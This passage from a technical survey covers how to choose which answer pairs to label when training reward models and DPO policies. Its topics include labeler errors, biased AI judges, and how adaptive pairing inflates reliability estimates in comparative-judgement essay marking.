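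With enough labels, the loss of the DPO-trained policy is very likely to be at most a constant times trace/n. No other way of learning from the same labels can bring the average loss below a smaller constant times trace/n. The two constants may differ greatly. They also include the effect of the choice rates, which the trace leaves out, so the criterion has the same weakness as Dope when some pairs in the pool have an obvious winner.

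I depends on the best policy, which is unknown before training. The developer uses the starting model instead, assuming that the penalty keeps the trained policy close to it. The guarantee weakens the further apart the two are.

In simulations that satisfied all the assumptions, this substitute did almost as well as a design based on the true parameters. Choosing pairs uniformly needed more labels. The worst method drew answers with the same probabilities as the starting model, and in the simplest simulation it barely improved with more labels. This is worrying because developers do something similar when they sample two answers and send them to a labeler. However, the simulated starting models strongly favored a few answers, which suits the trace design. Sampling from a language model that gives varied answers would waste fewer labels.

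The IMDb experiments used GPT-2-large as the model and a sentiment classifier as the reward. In the first experiment, each of 1,000 prompts had a single pair of answers. The trace design chose 175 of these prompts, and the baseline used the first 175. In the second, each of 175 prompts had eight answers, which make 28 possible pairs. The trace design chose one pair per prompt, and the baseline compared the first two answers. The trace design gave a better trade-off between reward and drift from the starting model in both experiments, over 30 runs of the first and 80 of the second.

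The Anthropic experiment used 80,400 or 96,480 of 160,800 recorded human comparisons to train a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with the ones people had preferred in the dataset, on 500 prompts at each of three sampling temperatures. The trace design had a higher win rate than the baseline at every temperature with both budgets. The evidence is weaker than the size of the dataset suggests, because each win rate has a margin of error of about four points and the baseline took the first comparisons in the file instead of a random sample, so any ordering in the file could have affected the result. Each prompt also had only one pair, so the experiment did not test generating many answers and choosing among them.

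### Changing how answers are sampled

A developer can also change which answers the model generates. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) does this during DPO training, once the policy has begun to move away from the starting model. For half the pairs, the current policy generates both answers as usual. For the other half, two modified versions of the policy generate one answer each. One version exaggerates the changes training has made so far, and the other partly undoes them. With β at 0.1, the first version's word scores are 10% further from the starting model's than the current policy's are, and the second version's are 10% closer.

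This happens because DPO adjusts the policy in proportion to the error in the predicted choice rate, whereas the developer wants to correct errors in the reward. If the true reward gap between two answers is 1 and the policy implies 0, the choice rate is off by 23 percentage points. If the true gap is 4 and the policy implies 3, the reward error is the same, but the choice rate is off by only 3 points. DPO therefore corrects errors about wide gaps too slowly.

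PILAF compensates by producing more wide-gap pairs. In its exact form, it multiplies the usual frequency of each pair by a number proportional to 1/(p × (1 − p)), where p is the predicted choice rate. Relative to near-ties, pairs with a predicted gap of 3 become about 5.5 times as common as they usually are. This is compatible with the advice to label near-ties, which Feng and colleagues repeat in a general lemma, along with the advice to choose answers whose effects on the model's parameters differ a lot. Each wide-gap label contains less information by the factor p × (1 − p), and the higher frequency cancels this. The labels are then most precise in the directions where the policy's performance is most sensitive.

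The team tested a simplified version on Llama 3.1 8B, using Anthropic's prompts and an existing reward model as the labeler. The table shows the results when the reward model labeled a large batch between training rounds. The objective is the reward minus 0.1 times the drift.

| How the two answers were produced | Reward | Drift from starting model | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
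| Best and worst of eight, by the policy's own implied reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| One from the policy, one from the starting model | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

PILAF reached the final reward of the other methods about halfway through training, which Feng and colleagues count as a saving of around 40% in labels and computation. Generating the answers takes 1.5 times as much computation as usual, but this is minor compared with the work of labeling if people provide the labels. When the team collected new labels at every training step, PILAF's objective was −6.42, compared with −6.77 for the best and worst of eight and −7.11 for ordinary sampling. The same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results, so these tests, like those of Shen and colleagues, assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds.

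### One batch or many

The trace design can choose pairs without any labels, which suits a developer who sends a single large order to a labeling company, but it can't correct a bad first guess. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule and APO can, though in their pure form they need each label before choosing the next pair.

*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* offers a compromise called lazy updates. The algorithm collects candidate pairs until labeling them all would increase the determinant of the information matrix by a set factor. It then chooses which of these pairs to label, and people can label them in parallel. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. With ten features of limited size and a factor of two, 10,000 candidates need at most about 100 batches, and a million need at most about 170.

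Within each batch, the algorithm picks pairs greedily for D-optimality and stops once they provide as much information as labeling every candidate once. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, with artificial labels, this version performed best and used far fewer labels than the versions that labeled everything. The batch version of APO uses a cruder method, scoring each pair once per batch and taking the top ones, so it has the same problem with near-duplicates as BALD.

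Adaptive selection also complicates the statistics, because the confidence intervals in Zhao and Jun's main theorem hold only if the choice of pairs did not depend on earlier labels. Their full method therefore ends by collecting a new label for every choice of pair it made in the main rounds and fitting the final model to those new labels alone. This doubles the number of labels needed for those rounds. Zhao and Jun skipped this step in their experiments and used all the labels they had.

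### Cycles, missing features and wrong labels

The theory behind all these methods assumes that each answer has one true score and that people's choices reflect it. In the Bradley-Terry model, if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A must beat C by an even larger margin. The combined choices of a group can easily violate this. Suppose a third of labelers rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the votes. A Bradley-Terry model fits these labels best by giving all three answers the same score. Under Zhao and Jun's rule, people would keep labeling these pairs because they look like unresolved near-ties, although each has a clear majority.

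There may be no single "best answer". *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (2021) defines a Condorcet winner as an option that beats every other one in a direct comparison. According to *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026), the standard search-ranking dataset MSLR-WEB10k has no such winner. A Borda winner, the option with the highest average win rate against the others, always exists, but it can differ from the Condorcet winner. If 60% of labelers rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, then A beats each of the others with 60%. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so its average is 70%. A developer who wants the answer that most people prefer to any other should choose A, while B is better for avoiding answers that many people rank last.

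The methods also take the features as given. Zhao and Jun froze their language model partly so that the theory would apply. The trace design used the starting model's internal features, compressed to 128 numbers in the Anthropic experiment, while DPO changed the whole network. If those features miss something people care about, such as whether a citation is real, the confidence intervals can be narrow and wrong. Zhao and Jun's rule would then stop labeling a pair because it seemed clear which answer people preferred, and no later step would check it.

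Wrong labels affect the three goals differently. In the earlier example of a sound proof and a flawed one that labelers can't tell apart, Zhao and Jun's rule could use many of its comparisons on the pair, because the estimated gap would stay near zero. APO would stop choosing the pair once it had measured the gap precisely, and the trace design would not adjust to the labelers' split because it chooses pairs in advance. None of the three would correct the error. The experiments provide little evidence about this risk, because their labels came from a program or from choices people had already recorded, and none of the teams checked those choices against a more reliable judgment.

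## How labeler errors change which pairs are worth asking

The Bradley-Terry model already allows for some mistakes. For example, it predicts that a labeler will pick the lower-scoring answer 27% of the time when the reward gap is 1. Most of the designs described so far depend on such rates being right. But real labelers sometimes make random mistakes, give up on close pairs, differ from one another, or share a bias. Each of these changes which pairs are most worth labeling, though not all in the same direction.

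### Random slips

Suppose that on 30% of pairs, however different the answers are, the labeler isn't paying attention and in effect flips a coin. If p is the Bradley-Terry choice rate, the observed rate is

q = 0.7 × p + 0.15

The Fisher information that one label gives about the reward gap is, as before, the squared slope divided by the variance:

I = (0.7 × p × (1 − p))² / (q × (1 − q))

On a near-tie, p and q are both 50%, so the coin flips don't change the variance. They reduce the slope to 70% of its earlier value, and because information depends on the square of the slope, 49% of it remains. On a pair with a gap of 2.4, the slope shrinks by the same factor, but the variance also more than doubles, because the expected winner now wins 79% of the time instead of 92%. Only 23% of the information remains at that gap, and 6% remains at a gap of 4.

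Labeler errors remove more information from wide-gap pairs than from close ones, because wide-gap pairs are informative mostly through upsets, where the labeler picks the expected loser. An upset can mean the gap is smaller than the developer thought. At a gap of 2.4, an attentive labeler produces an upset 8% of the time. When labelers sometimes slip and answer at random, the rate rises to 21%, and 72% of those upsets are random answers.

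Slips therefore move the most informative pair closer to a tie. In the earlier example with a single unknown weight on politeness, the best gap falls from 2.4 to about 1.7. Even at that gap, a label gives only 29% as much information as the best label from an attentive labeler, so the developer needs about three and a half times as many labels. If the pair is a near-tie because large differences between the answers cancel, about twice as many labels are enough.

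A developer who fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to these labels will also underestimate the gaps. A true gap of 2.4 gives a choice rate of 79%, which the model converts to a gap of 1.3. Since no answer can win more than 85% of the time, no gap can look larger than about 1.7. Adding the slip rate to the model fixes this, much as adding a guessing floor does in a model of multiple-choice test scores. The developer can estimate the rate from check questions with an obvious answer, because a labeler who gets 15% of them wrong is probably guessing on about 30%.

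### Guessing on close pairs

Other errors depend on the gap. A labeler may look for a difference between two answers, fail to find one, and pick at random. Suppose labelers guess with probability e^(−gap). They always guess when the scores are equal, 61% of the time at a gap of 0.5, and 9% of the time at a gap of 2.4. The table shows how much information a label gives about the gap in each case.

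| Reward gap | Bradley-Terry errors only | Coin flips on 30% of all pairs | Guessing mostly on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.123 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.235 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.085 | 0.192 |
| 2.4 | 0.076 | 0.017 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.026 |

When labelers guess on close pairs, comparing two equally good answers provides no information, because making one slightly better would barely change how often it wins. The most informative gap is about 1.2, where labelers pick the better answer 69% of the time. Wide-gap pairs are slightly more informative than in the Bradley-Terry column, because labelers guess less as the gap grows, which makes the choice rate rise faster. To use that extra information, the developer would need an accurate model of when labelers guess.

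Near-ties become a problem when labelers stop noticing small differences at all. Uncertain choices alone are not a reason to avoid these pairs, because the Bradley-Terry model also predicts uncertainty when two answers are nearly equal in quality.

Asking people the same question twice gives some idea of how common errors are. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* experiment, labelers picked the same answer three days later in 51 of 75 cases (68%). If someone picks their usual favorite with probability p each time, their two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a match rate of 68% means p is about 80%. The same formula gives about 85% for choices labelers first called "much better" and 71% for those they first called "slightly better".

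A person who flipped a coin on 30% of pairs and was perfectly consistent on the rest would produce a rate of 85%. But the Bradley-Terry model without any slips predicts the same rate for a gap of 1.7, and the repeats don't show which explanation is right. The sample is also small, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Some of the changes of mind may have been slight, because a switch to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. The conditions were fairly favorable, though, since participants judged answers to their own questions, and a language model had screened 100 pairs per person to find the 15 whose answers differed most because of what the chatbot remembered about the user.

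A larger experiment could separate slips from guessing by showing people pairs with an obvious winner twice. If slips make 30% of answers random, however obvious the winner, a person's two answers can match at most about 75% of the time. If people guess only on close pairs, the match rate should approach 100%.

### Adding coin tosses to a simulated ranking

Jayasinghe and colleagues tested rules for choosing which essays teachers should compare, varying the amount of noise and then adding slips. The quality of their simulated essays had a typical spread of 15 points. For every comparison, the program drew a noisy score for each essay, and the higher score won. An essay that is 15 points better wins 98% of the time with noise of 5 points and 86% of the time with noise of 10 points.

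As the noise grew, the near-tie rule's lead shrank. It was still ahead at a noise level of 5, but at 10 it fell behind a rule called KG-SSR. KG-SSR calculates how the estimates would change if either essay in a pair won, then picks the pair expected to spread the estimated scores furthest apart relative to their uncertainty. The team thinks the near-tie rule fails at high noise because it picks pairs whose uncertainty comes from the noise itself. Even at a noise level of 10, the near-tie rule gave better estimates of how likely each essay was to take each place in the ranking.

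To test the effect of slips, the team used 10 essays and 100 comparisons and replaced a growing share of the outcomes with coin tosses. At a noise level of 5, the near-tie rule put a median of 4.4% of pairs (2 out of 45) in the wrong order, both with no coin tosses and with 30% coin tosses. The table gives the largest share of coin tosses at which each rule still met an accuracy target.

| Noise | Near-tie rule, at most 10% of pairs wrong | KG-SSR, at most 10% wrong | Near-tie rule, at most 5% wrong | KG-SSR, at most 5% wrong |
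|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 0% | not reached | not reached |

The near-tie rule usually tolerated more coin-flip labels, which fits the calculation that near-ties lose the least information to slips. Near-ties still lose about half their information when 30% of labels are coin flips, so the test doesn't show that slips at this rate are generally harmless. The test's 100 comparisons were probably more than the near-tie rule needed, and a median that moves in steps of one pair in 45 can hide small losses. A ranking also depends only on the order of the scores, whereas training a policy depends on the sizes of the gaps between them, which slips distort.

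Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that replacing some human judgments with coin tosses might save money. Leaving those comparisons out would save just as much and should give a ranking at least as good, because a coin toss carries no information.

### Choosing the labeler along with the pair

So far every labeler has had the same error rate. Two years before their survey, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, proposed choosing the pair and the labeler together. They give each labeler a reliability β for each topic, such as law or music. Like the labeler's quality in the model of check questions, it multiplies the reward gap:

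P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × reward gap))

The information about the reward weights becomes

I(w) = β² × p × (1 − p) × x xᵀ

where p is that labeler's own choice rate and x is the difference in features. On a near-tie, a labeler with β = 2 gives four times as much information as one with β = 1. But on a pair with a gap of 3, the less reliable labeler gives more than four times as much. The more reliable one picks the better answer 99.8% of the time, which shows which answer is better but hardly anything about the size of the gap. The two are equally informative at a gap of about 1.7.

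Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable labeler is not always the most informative. They take this as a reason to ask people from other fields, as well as lawyers, to compare answers to legal questions. The theorem doesn't really support that advice, because it assumes that a non-lawyer has the same preferences as a lawyer and just applies them less consistently. The less consistent labeler can be more informative in the model because the errors follow a known formula, so their frequency reveals the size of the gap between the two answers.

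The result also depends on what the developer wants to know and how labelers err. If only the order of two answers matters, the more reliable labeler is always the better choice. The same is true if labelers differ only in how often they slip, because a labeler who slips more gives the same signal with extra noise and so is not more informative on any pair. Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, assumes that each labeler has a probability η of reporting the choice that the Bradley-Terry model generates, and otherwise reports the opposite. An η of 0.85 produces exactly the same choice rates as flipping a coin on 30% of pairs. Crowd-BT also chooses pairs and labelers together, using expected information gain.

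Under the model with β, less reliable labelers should get pairs that differ more. With a single unknown weight, the best gap is 2.4/β, which is 1.2 for a labeler with β = 2 and 4.8 for one with β = 0.5. A developer would therefore give easier pairs to a labeler who is vague about quality, but closer pairs to one who is occasionally inattentive.

The selection procedure extends the greedy D-optimal algorithm. At each step, it calculates the following for every combination of pair and labeler:

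gain = log(1 + β² × p × (1 − p) × xᵀA⁻¹x)

The method asks the labeler with the largest gain about the corresponding pair, refits the reward model, and repeats. Liu and colleagues prove that with enough labels this approaches the D-optimal design over pairs and labelers together, which is at least as good as choosing only the pairs or only the labelers. They report more accurate reward estimates than existing methods in simulations and on several preference datasets, including PRISM, which records who gave each label.

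The theory assumes that the developer knows every β, but the developer has to estimate each one from earlier labels. Even with ideal check questions, estimating a β of about 1 with a standard error of 0.2 takes 57 labels. Doing this for each of twenty labelers on each of ten topics would take about 11,400. A developer could reduce this number by assuming that each labeler is similarly reliable on related topics. The selection rule also doesn't account for how many pairs someone has already judged or what their time costs, so without limits it could send most of the work to a few people.

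### Biases that selection exposes

More labels reduce the effect of random errors, but they can't remove an error that pushes every choice the same way. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), a proposal for auditing preference data, applies this to labelers' moods and stress levels. If these vary independently around a neutral average, their effects tend to cancel out. If stressful working conditions persistently make labelers favor, for example, warm and reassuring answers, the reward model will learn to favor them too. Shared conditions can also make errors correlated between people. With a correlation of 0.05, averaging 100 labels is only about as precise as averaging 17 independent ones. The paper presents the influence of labelers' states as a hypothesis to test and doesn't claim that it has affected any particular model.

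Rules that select near-ties are especially vulnerable to a labeler bias toward warmer answers. Suppose the bias adds 0.5 to the warmer answer's score. If the colder answer is better by 0.3, it wins only 45% of the time, so most labelers pick the worse answer, whereas a colder answer that is better by 3 still wins 92% of the time. Repeating the question would not reveal the problem, because the new labels would be biased in the same way.

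An AI judge is a model that labels pairs in place of people, and it can be biased. In *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that choosing pairs actively can expose biases that random selection would hide. Suppose people choose the more polite of two otherwise equal answers 60% of the time, while the judge chooses it 70% of the time on programming prompts and 50% of the time on casual chat. If half the pairs come from each, the errors cancel and the judge's average is the correct 60%. If a selection rule takes 80% of its pairs from programming, perhaps because earlier labels covered it poorly, the average rises to 66%. For pairs that differ by one unit of politeness, this raises the estimated weight on politeness from 0.41 to 0.66. Further labels chosen in the same way would make the developer more confident in the wrong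 estimate.

Even if the judge has been checked against people beforehand, its probabilities can be wrong for the pairs the selection rule picks. The check might show that when the judge gives an answer a 70% chance of winning, people prefer it 70% of the time, but that is an average over the pairs used in the check, and the selection rule picks a different mix.

The correction that Du and colleagues propose affects both how the developer fits the labels and which pairs the judge sees. They add a second set of weights to the Bradley-Terry formula for the judge's bias, and estimate it together with the reward weights from a mixture of judge labels and trusted human ones. When choosing pairs, they discount any information that could equally well be evidence of bias. With one reward weight and one bias weight, what remains is

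information about the reward − (overlap)² / information about the bias

For example, suppose the judge may favor longer answers but people don't care about length. The judge labels 100 near-ties in which the more accurate answer is always one unit more accurate and one unit longer. If we ignore the possible bias, the labels give 25 units of information about the weight on accuracy. But the information about the bias and the overlap between the two are also 25, so none remains once we account for the bias, and we can't tell from these labels whether the judge rewards accuracy or length. If the more accurate answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, the overlap is zero and all 25 units remain. Showing answers in random order works against position bias for the same reason.

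The full method, NAOD, also gives more weight to errors that would change the trained policy. Du and colleagues tested it on 49,635 comparisons from Chatbot Arena with 17 AI judges, using budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. The table shows how far the resulting policy fell short of the best one, measured with a reward model fitted to separate human labels, and how often the new reward model predicted people's choices.

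| How the team chose pairs for the judge | Shortfall (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Predictions closest to 50/50 | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| NAOD without the discount for bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-optimal | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Choosing near-ties was worse than both random selection and collecting no new labels. Bias may not be the only reason, because the reward model had just two features, and near-ties tend to leave one direction almost unmeasured. All the selection methods fitted the judge's bias in the same way, so the table compares only their choices of pairs. Without the discount for bias, the method reduced the shortfall from 4.88 under random selection to 2.81. Adding the discount brought a smaller improvement, to 1.99. NAOD also predicted people's choices only 0.05 percentage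 points better than random selection, so its advantage depends heavily on the reward model that Du and colleagues used to measure the shortfall.

The method needs a good description of how the judge errs. In this test, Du and colleagues learned this from 8,575 earlier comparisons that both humans and the judge had labeled, which they did not count towards the budgets. In a simulation with 960 human and 960 judge labels, the discount for bias made results worse when there were few earlier comparisons, made no difference when there were around 960, and improved results when there were 1,920. To account for a bias that human labelers share, the developer would also need a more trustworthy set of labels to compare theirs with.

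### Recording how strong a preference is

On an easy pair, a labeler's choice shows which answer is better but little about how much better. The better answer wins 98% of the time when the reward gap is 4 and 99.8% of the time when it is 6, so distinguishing these gaps takes many labels. If the labeler also indicates how strong the preference is, one comparison can give a rough estimate of the gap. Suppose this estimate has a standard error of 2 at every gap. Its Fisher information is then 1/2², or 0.25. That is the same as for a choice between near-tied answers, and 14 times as much as for a choice alone at a gap of 4.

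Knowing how strong a preference is can also make some comparisons unnecessary. If someone strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, they presumably prefer B to C. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of information to train reward models. Its main example of a strength signal is response time, since people often choose faster when their preference is strong. Because some people are faster than others, the method compares times only within a group, such as one labeler's choices. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger reward gaps between the two answers. When a group has only one comparison, this reduces to the usual Bradley-Terry training.

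In simulations where response times did depend on the reward gap, ResponseRank matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data. When Kaufmann and colleagues shuffled the times, much of the benefit disappeared. They then used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people labeled each pair, and tested three strength signals on the benchmark RewardBench 2:

- Agreement between the four labelers raised the score by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. It matched that training's final score with about 30% fewer pairs.
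- Stated strength, recorded as "slight" or "clear", raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- Response time did not help. The labelers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which may have obscured how long the choice itself took.

These overall scores don't show whether the benefit came from easy pairs, which is what the calculation would suggest. Agreement, the only signal that clearly worked, is also the most expensive, because a developer who normally buys one label per pair would have to buy four. Stated strength costs much less, but ResponseRank could use only part of it, because it can rank two comparisons only if the same labeler called one clear and the other slight.

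## How adaptive pairing can distort its own results

Since the late 2000s, exam researchers have used adaptive pairing to mark essays and coursework by comparison. For several years the results looked more reliable than ordinary marking, but some of that apparent reliability came from the pairing itself. When software uses its provisional scores to pick each new pair, those scores can look much more certain than they are.

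### Marking by comparison

In adaptive comparative judgement, examiners compare two pieces of student work and say which is better. Software fits a Bradley-Terry score to each piece, then pairs pieces with similar current scores, much as an adaptive exam matches questions to ability. Pollitt (2012) wrote in *Comparative judgement for assessment* that the method can generate "extremely reliable results".

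*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes the first full trial, at Goldsmiths, University of London, in which 28 people, mostly teachers, compared 357 design portfolios. The software paired portfolios at random in the first round, then by number of wins in the next three, as in a Swiss chess tournament. After that, it re-estimated every score after each round and tried to pair portfolios whose scores differed by about 0.67 units. At that gap, the better portfolio should win two times out of three, and the comparison gives 90% as much information as one between portfolios with equal scores. The trial stopped after 17 rounds, when the team had compared less than 6% of the possible pairs, with a reported reliability of 0.95. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt,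 2012) reported 0.97 for 564 geography essays.

Both figures are values of a statistic called scale separation reliability:

reliability = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. Subtracting MSE from the total variance, SD², gives an estimate of the variance that comes from real differences in quality. In the Goldsmiths trial, the standard deviation was about 3 and the typical standard error was 0.67, so the reliability was 1 − 0.67²/3², or 0.95.

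Reliability is calculated from the spread of the fitted scores and their standard errors. Both come from the same fit, so anything that spreads the scores out without increasing the standard errors will raise the reliability. Ten comparisons with closely matched opponents give an essay a squared standard error of about 0.4. With that error, increasing the standard deviation of the scores from 1 to 2 raises the reliability from 0.60 to 0.90, whether or not the extra spread is real.

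### How early luck stretches the scale

Suppose 100 essays are equally good, so every comparison is a coin toss. The first round produces 50 winners and 50 losers by luck. Adaptive software then mostly pairs winners with winners and losers with losers. Only comparisons between a first-round winner and a first-round loser measure the gap between the two groups, and so far all 50 of those have gone the same way.

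Nine more rounds add 450 comparisons. With random pairing, about 227 of these are between a first-round winner and a first-round loser, and each half wins equally often. Counting the first round, the winners have then won 59% of the comparisons between the halves. If we give each half a single score, the scores differ by 0.36 units. If adaptive pairing allows only 50 such comparisons after the first round, the winners' share is 75% and the gap is 1.1 units. The true gap is zero in both cases, so random pairing corrects more of the error caused by luck in the first round.

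The same thing happens within each half. An essay's score also depends on its opponents' scores. One that wins three out of four comparisons scores 1.1 if its opponents are average, but 3.1 if they all score 2. An essay that reaches the top group by luck therefore gets credit for beating strong opponents, some of which are also there by luck. The standard errors stay small because the software keeps choosing pairs that look closely matched, so the reliability formula counts the extra spread in scores as real.

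This distortion is hard to notice afterwards. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* shows that a given set of results leads to the same Bradley-Terry estimates whether the pairs were random or adaptive. But adaptive pairing more often produces sets of results with extreme estimates. With enough comparisons the estimates would settle near the true values, but marking exercises usually stop long before that.

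### Tests on random data and real essays

In simulations reported in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) found that adaptive pairing could give a reliability above 0.8 even when the data were random. The true reliability of random data is zero, so a high value from an adaptive session does not show that the examiners agreed.

Pollitt objected that the simulations did not represent real marking. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, therefore compared adaptive and random pairing using examiners and 150 essays from an English exam for 16-year-olds. One group of examiners judged adaptive pairs and a separate group judged random ones. Examiners from the first group also judged every possible pair among 20 of the essays, so none of those pairs were chosen adaptively.

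| Design | Essays | Examiners | Comparisons per essay | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 150 | 18 | 14.4 | 0.97 |
| All against all | 20 | 17 | 17 | 0.82 |
| Random | 150 | 16 | 13.3 | 0.70 |

Scores from random pairs agreed slightly better than scores from adaptive pairs with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essay and for a different one. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, found the same with the students' English coursework and English literature results. They argue that if such a large improvement in reliability were real, the adaptive scores would have predicted other results better. They compared rank orders, which stretching alone cannot change, so adaptive pairing doesn't seem to have produced a better order either. The differences were small and came from one set of essays, so they are weak evidence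 that random pairing is better.

The stretching is clear in the reanalysis in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, where the standard deviation of the scores was 4.65 with adaptive pairs, 1.77 with random pairs and 1.52 with all the data combined. An essay one standard deviation above average should beat an average essay 99% of the time on the adaptive scale, but 82% of the time on the combined scale. If we keep the adaptive study's standard errors and replace its spread with 1.52, the reliability falls from 0.97 to about 0.72. This rough estimate is lower than the 0.82 from the 20 essays, so adaptive pairing may have had some real advantage, but much less than the reported figure implied.

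A more direct check is to have two separate teams assess the same work and correlate their scores. If 95% of the variance were real, the correlation should be about 0.95. Kimbell reports an International Baccalaureate trial with essays in which the reliability was 0.95 but the two teams' scores correlated at only 0.64. Two studies of mathematics work using the same software found much higher correlations, 0.86 and 0.87, with a reliability of about 0.9. The size of the problem evidently depends on the material, and perhaps on how well the examiners agree.

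Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, found a similar pattern across many studies. Reliability averaged 0.92 in 19 adaptive sessions and 0.85 in 32 non-adaptive ones with similar numbers of comparisons. The sessions differed in other ways, so inflation doesn't explain the whole gap, but Kinnear and colleagues left the adaptive sessions out of their main analysis because of the gap.

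The same problem affects how we should read simulations of adaptive methods. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos scored their Swiss method by its correlation with the true values, and a correlation doesn't change when all the scores stretch by the same factor. Their results therefore support the order their method produces, but not the size of the gaps between scores.

### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to make the pairing less adaptive. According to Kimbell, the company that ran the software simulated many sessions with different gaps between opponents. The reliability figure was most inflated in the first ten rounds and when examiners were inconsistent. The company's researchers recommended keeping opponents at least 1.5 to 2.5 units apart instead of 0.67, and waiting until round 15 to trust the reliability figure with a gap of 1.5, or until round 12 with a gap of 2.5. Bramley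 told Kimbell that a gap of 1.5 and 15 rounds seemed sensible.

This reduces the inflation, but it also gives up much of the benefit of choosing pairs adaptively. A comparison at a gap of 1.5 gives 60% as much information as a tie, and one at a gap of 2.5 gives 28%. Random pairs already average 50% if the true scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.9, which Bramley considers realistic. Adaptive pairing helps far more when quality varies widely. With a standard deviation of 6.6, the highest value in the company's simulations, random pairs average only 17%, because most of them have an obvious winner.

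Bramley asked Kimbell whether adaptivity was worthwhile, since random pairing gives a secure result with somewhat more rounds. Kimbell answered that developers should adjust the degree of adaptivity rather than treat it as all or nothing. That seems right for material of widely varying quality, but Bramley's doubt is better supported when items are already close in quality. With a standard deviation of 1, random pairs give 73% as much information as evenly matched pairs, so even a rule that always found evenly matched pairs could save only about a quarter of the comparisons.

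*The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, by Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer, removes the cause of the stretching by scoring essays on a fixed scale, much as pretesting fixes the difficulty of each question before an adaptive exam begins. Examiners first compared economics essays in random pairs, about 30 comparisons per essay, and 140 of these essays became a reference set with fixed scores. Each new essay is then compared only with reference essays, so a lucky win can change the new essay's score but not the scores of the essays it is compared with.

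Verhavert and colleagues tested this by placing 20 of the original essays back on the scale with ten comparisons each. With the most reliable reference set, the standard deviation of the essays' scores was 2.23, close to the original 2.15. With a reference set based on only eight comparisons per essay, it was 3.40. The fixed scores therefore need to be reliable, and they recommend a reliability of at least 0.80 for the reference set. In their simulations, the method was more accurate than near-random pairing after 20 comparisons per essay, and the scores were no more spread out than the true ones. But these results leave out the work of building the reference set, which is only worthwhile if many later essays use it.

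A third option is to correct the estimates afterwards. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* does this by simulation:

1. Fit scores to the real results.
2. Treat those scores as true and simulate the whole session many times, using the same pairing rule.
3. Measure how far the simulated estimates drift from the scores that generated them.
4. Subtract that drift from the original estimates.

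In tests with 100 items and 20 rounds, this method removed nearly all the bias. It requires the exact pairing rule, which was unavailable for the essay study, so it could not be applied there. It also corrects only the average stretch and can't identify which essays were lucky.

A cruder correction is a penalty that pulls extreme scores towards the middle. The usual penalty depends on each essay's share of wins, which carries little information about quality under adaptive pairing because strong and weak essays both win about half their comparisons. The α-adjustment instead adds α wins and α losses to each essay's record, spread evenly over all the other essays. These imaginary results work somewhat like the comparisons between distant essays that adaptive pairing leaves out. The table gives the standard deviation of the essay scores under each penalty.

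| Penalty | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Usual penalty | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| α-adjustment, α = 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The α-adjustment brings the scores from adaptive pairs close to those from the combined data, but the α value that works best for adaptive pairs shrinks the scores from random pairs too much. Without the combined data, an analyst would have had to guess how strong to make the adjustment.

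### Testing a reward model on ordinary pairs

Applying these findings to preference labels is an inference, because in the essay studies every item had its own score. A reward model scores answers from shared features, so one lucky win matters less if other answers with the same features lose. But the loop is similar, because the model's current estimates determine which pairs people label next. If the model is overconfident about which answer in a pair will win, people may never label that pair.

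Stretched scores would also make the policy drift further from its starting model than the developer intended. In the formula for the best policy, tripling every reward gap has the same effect as cutting the penalty strength β to a third. The developer would not see the problem in the reward model's accuracy, because stretching doesn't change the predicted winner of any pair.

The reliability statistic may also be misleading for answers from a strong model. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) notes that the statistic can overestimate reliability when people judge by different standards, and perhaps when the true variance between items is below 1. Both conditions could easily hold when labelers compare answers of similar quality.

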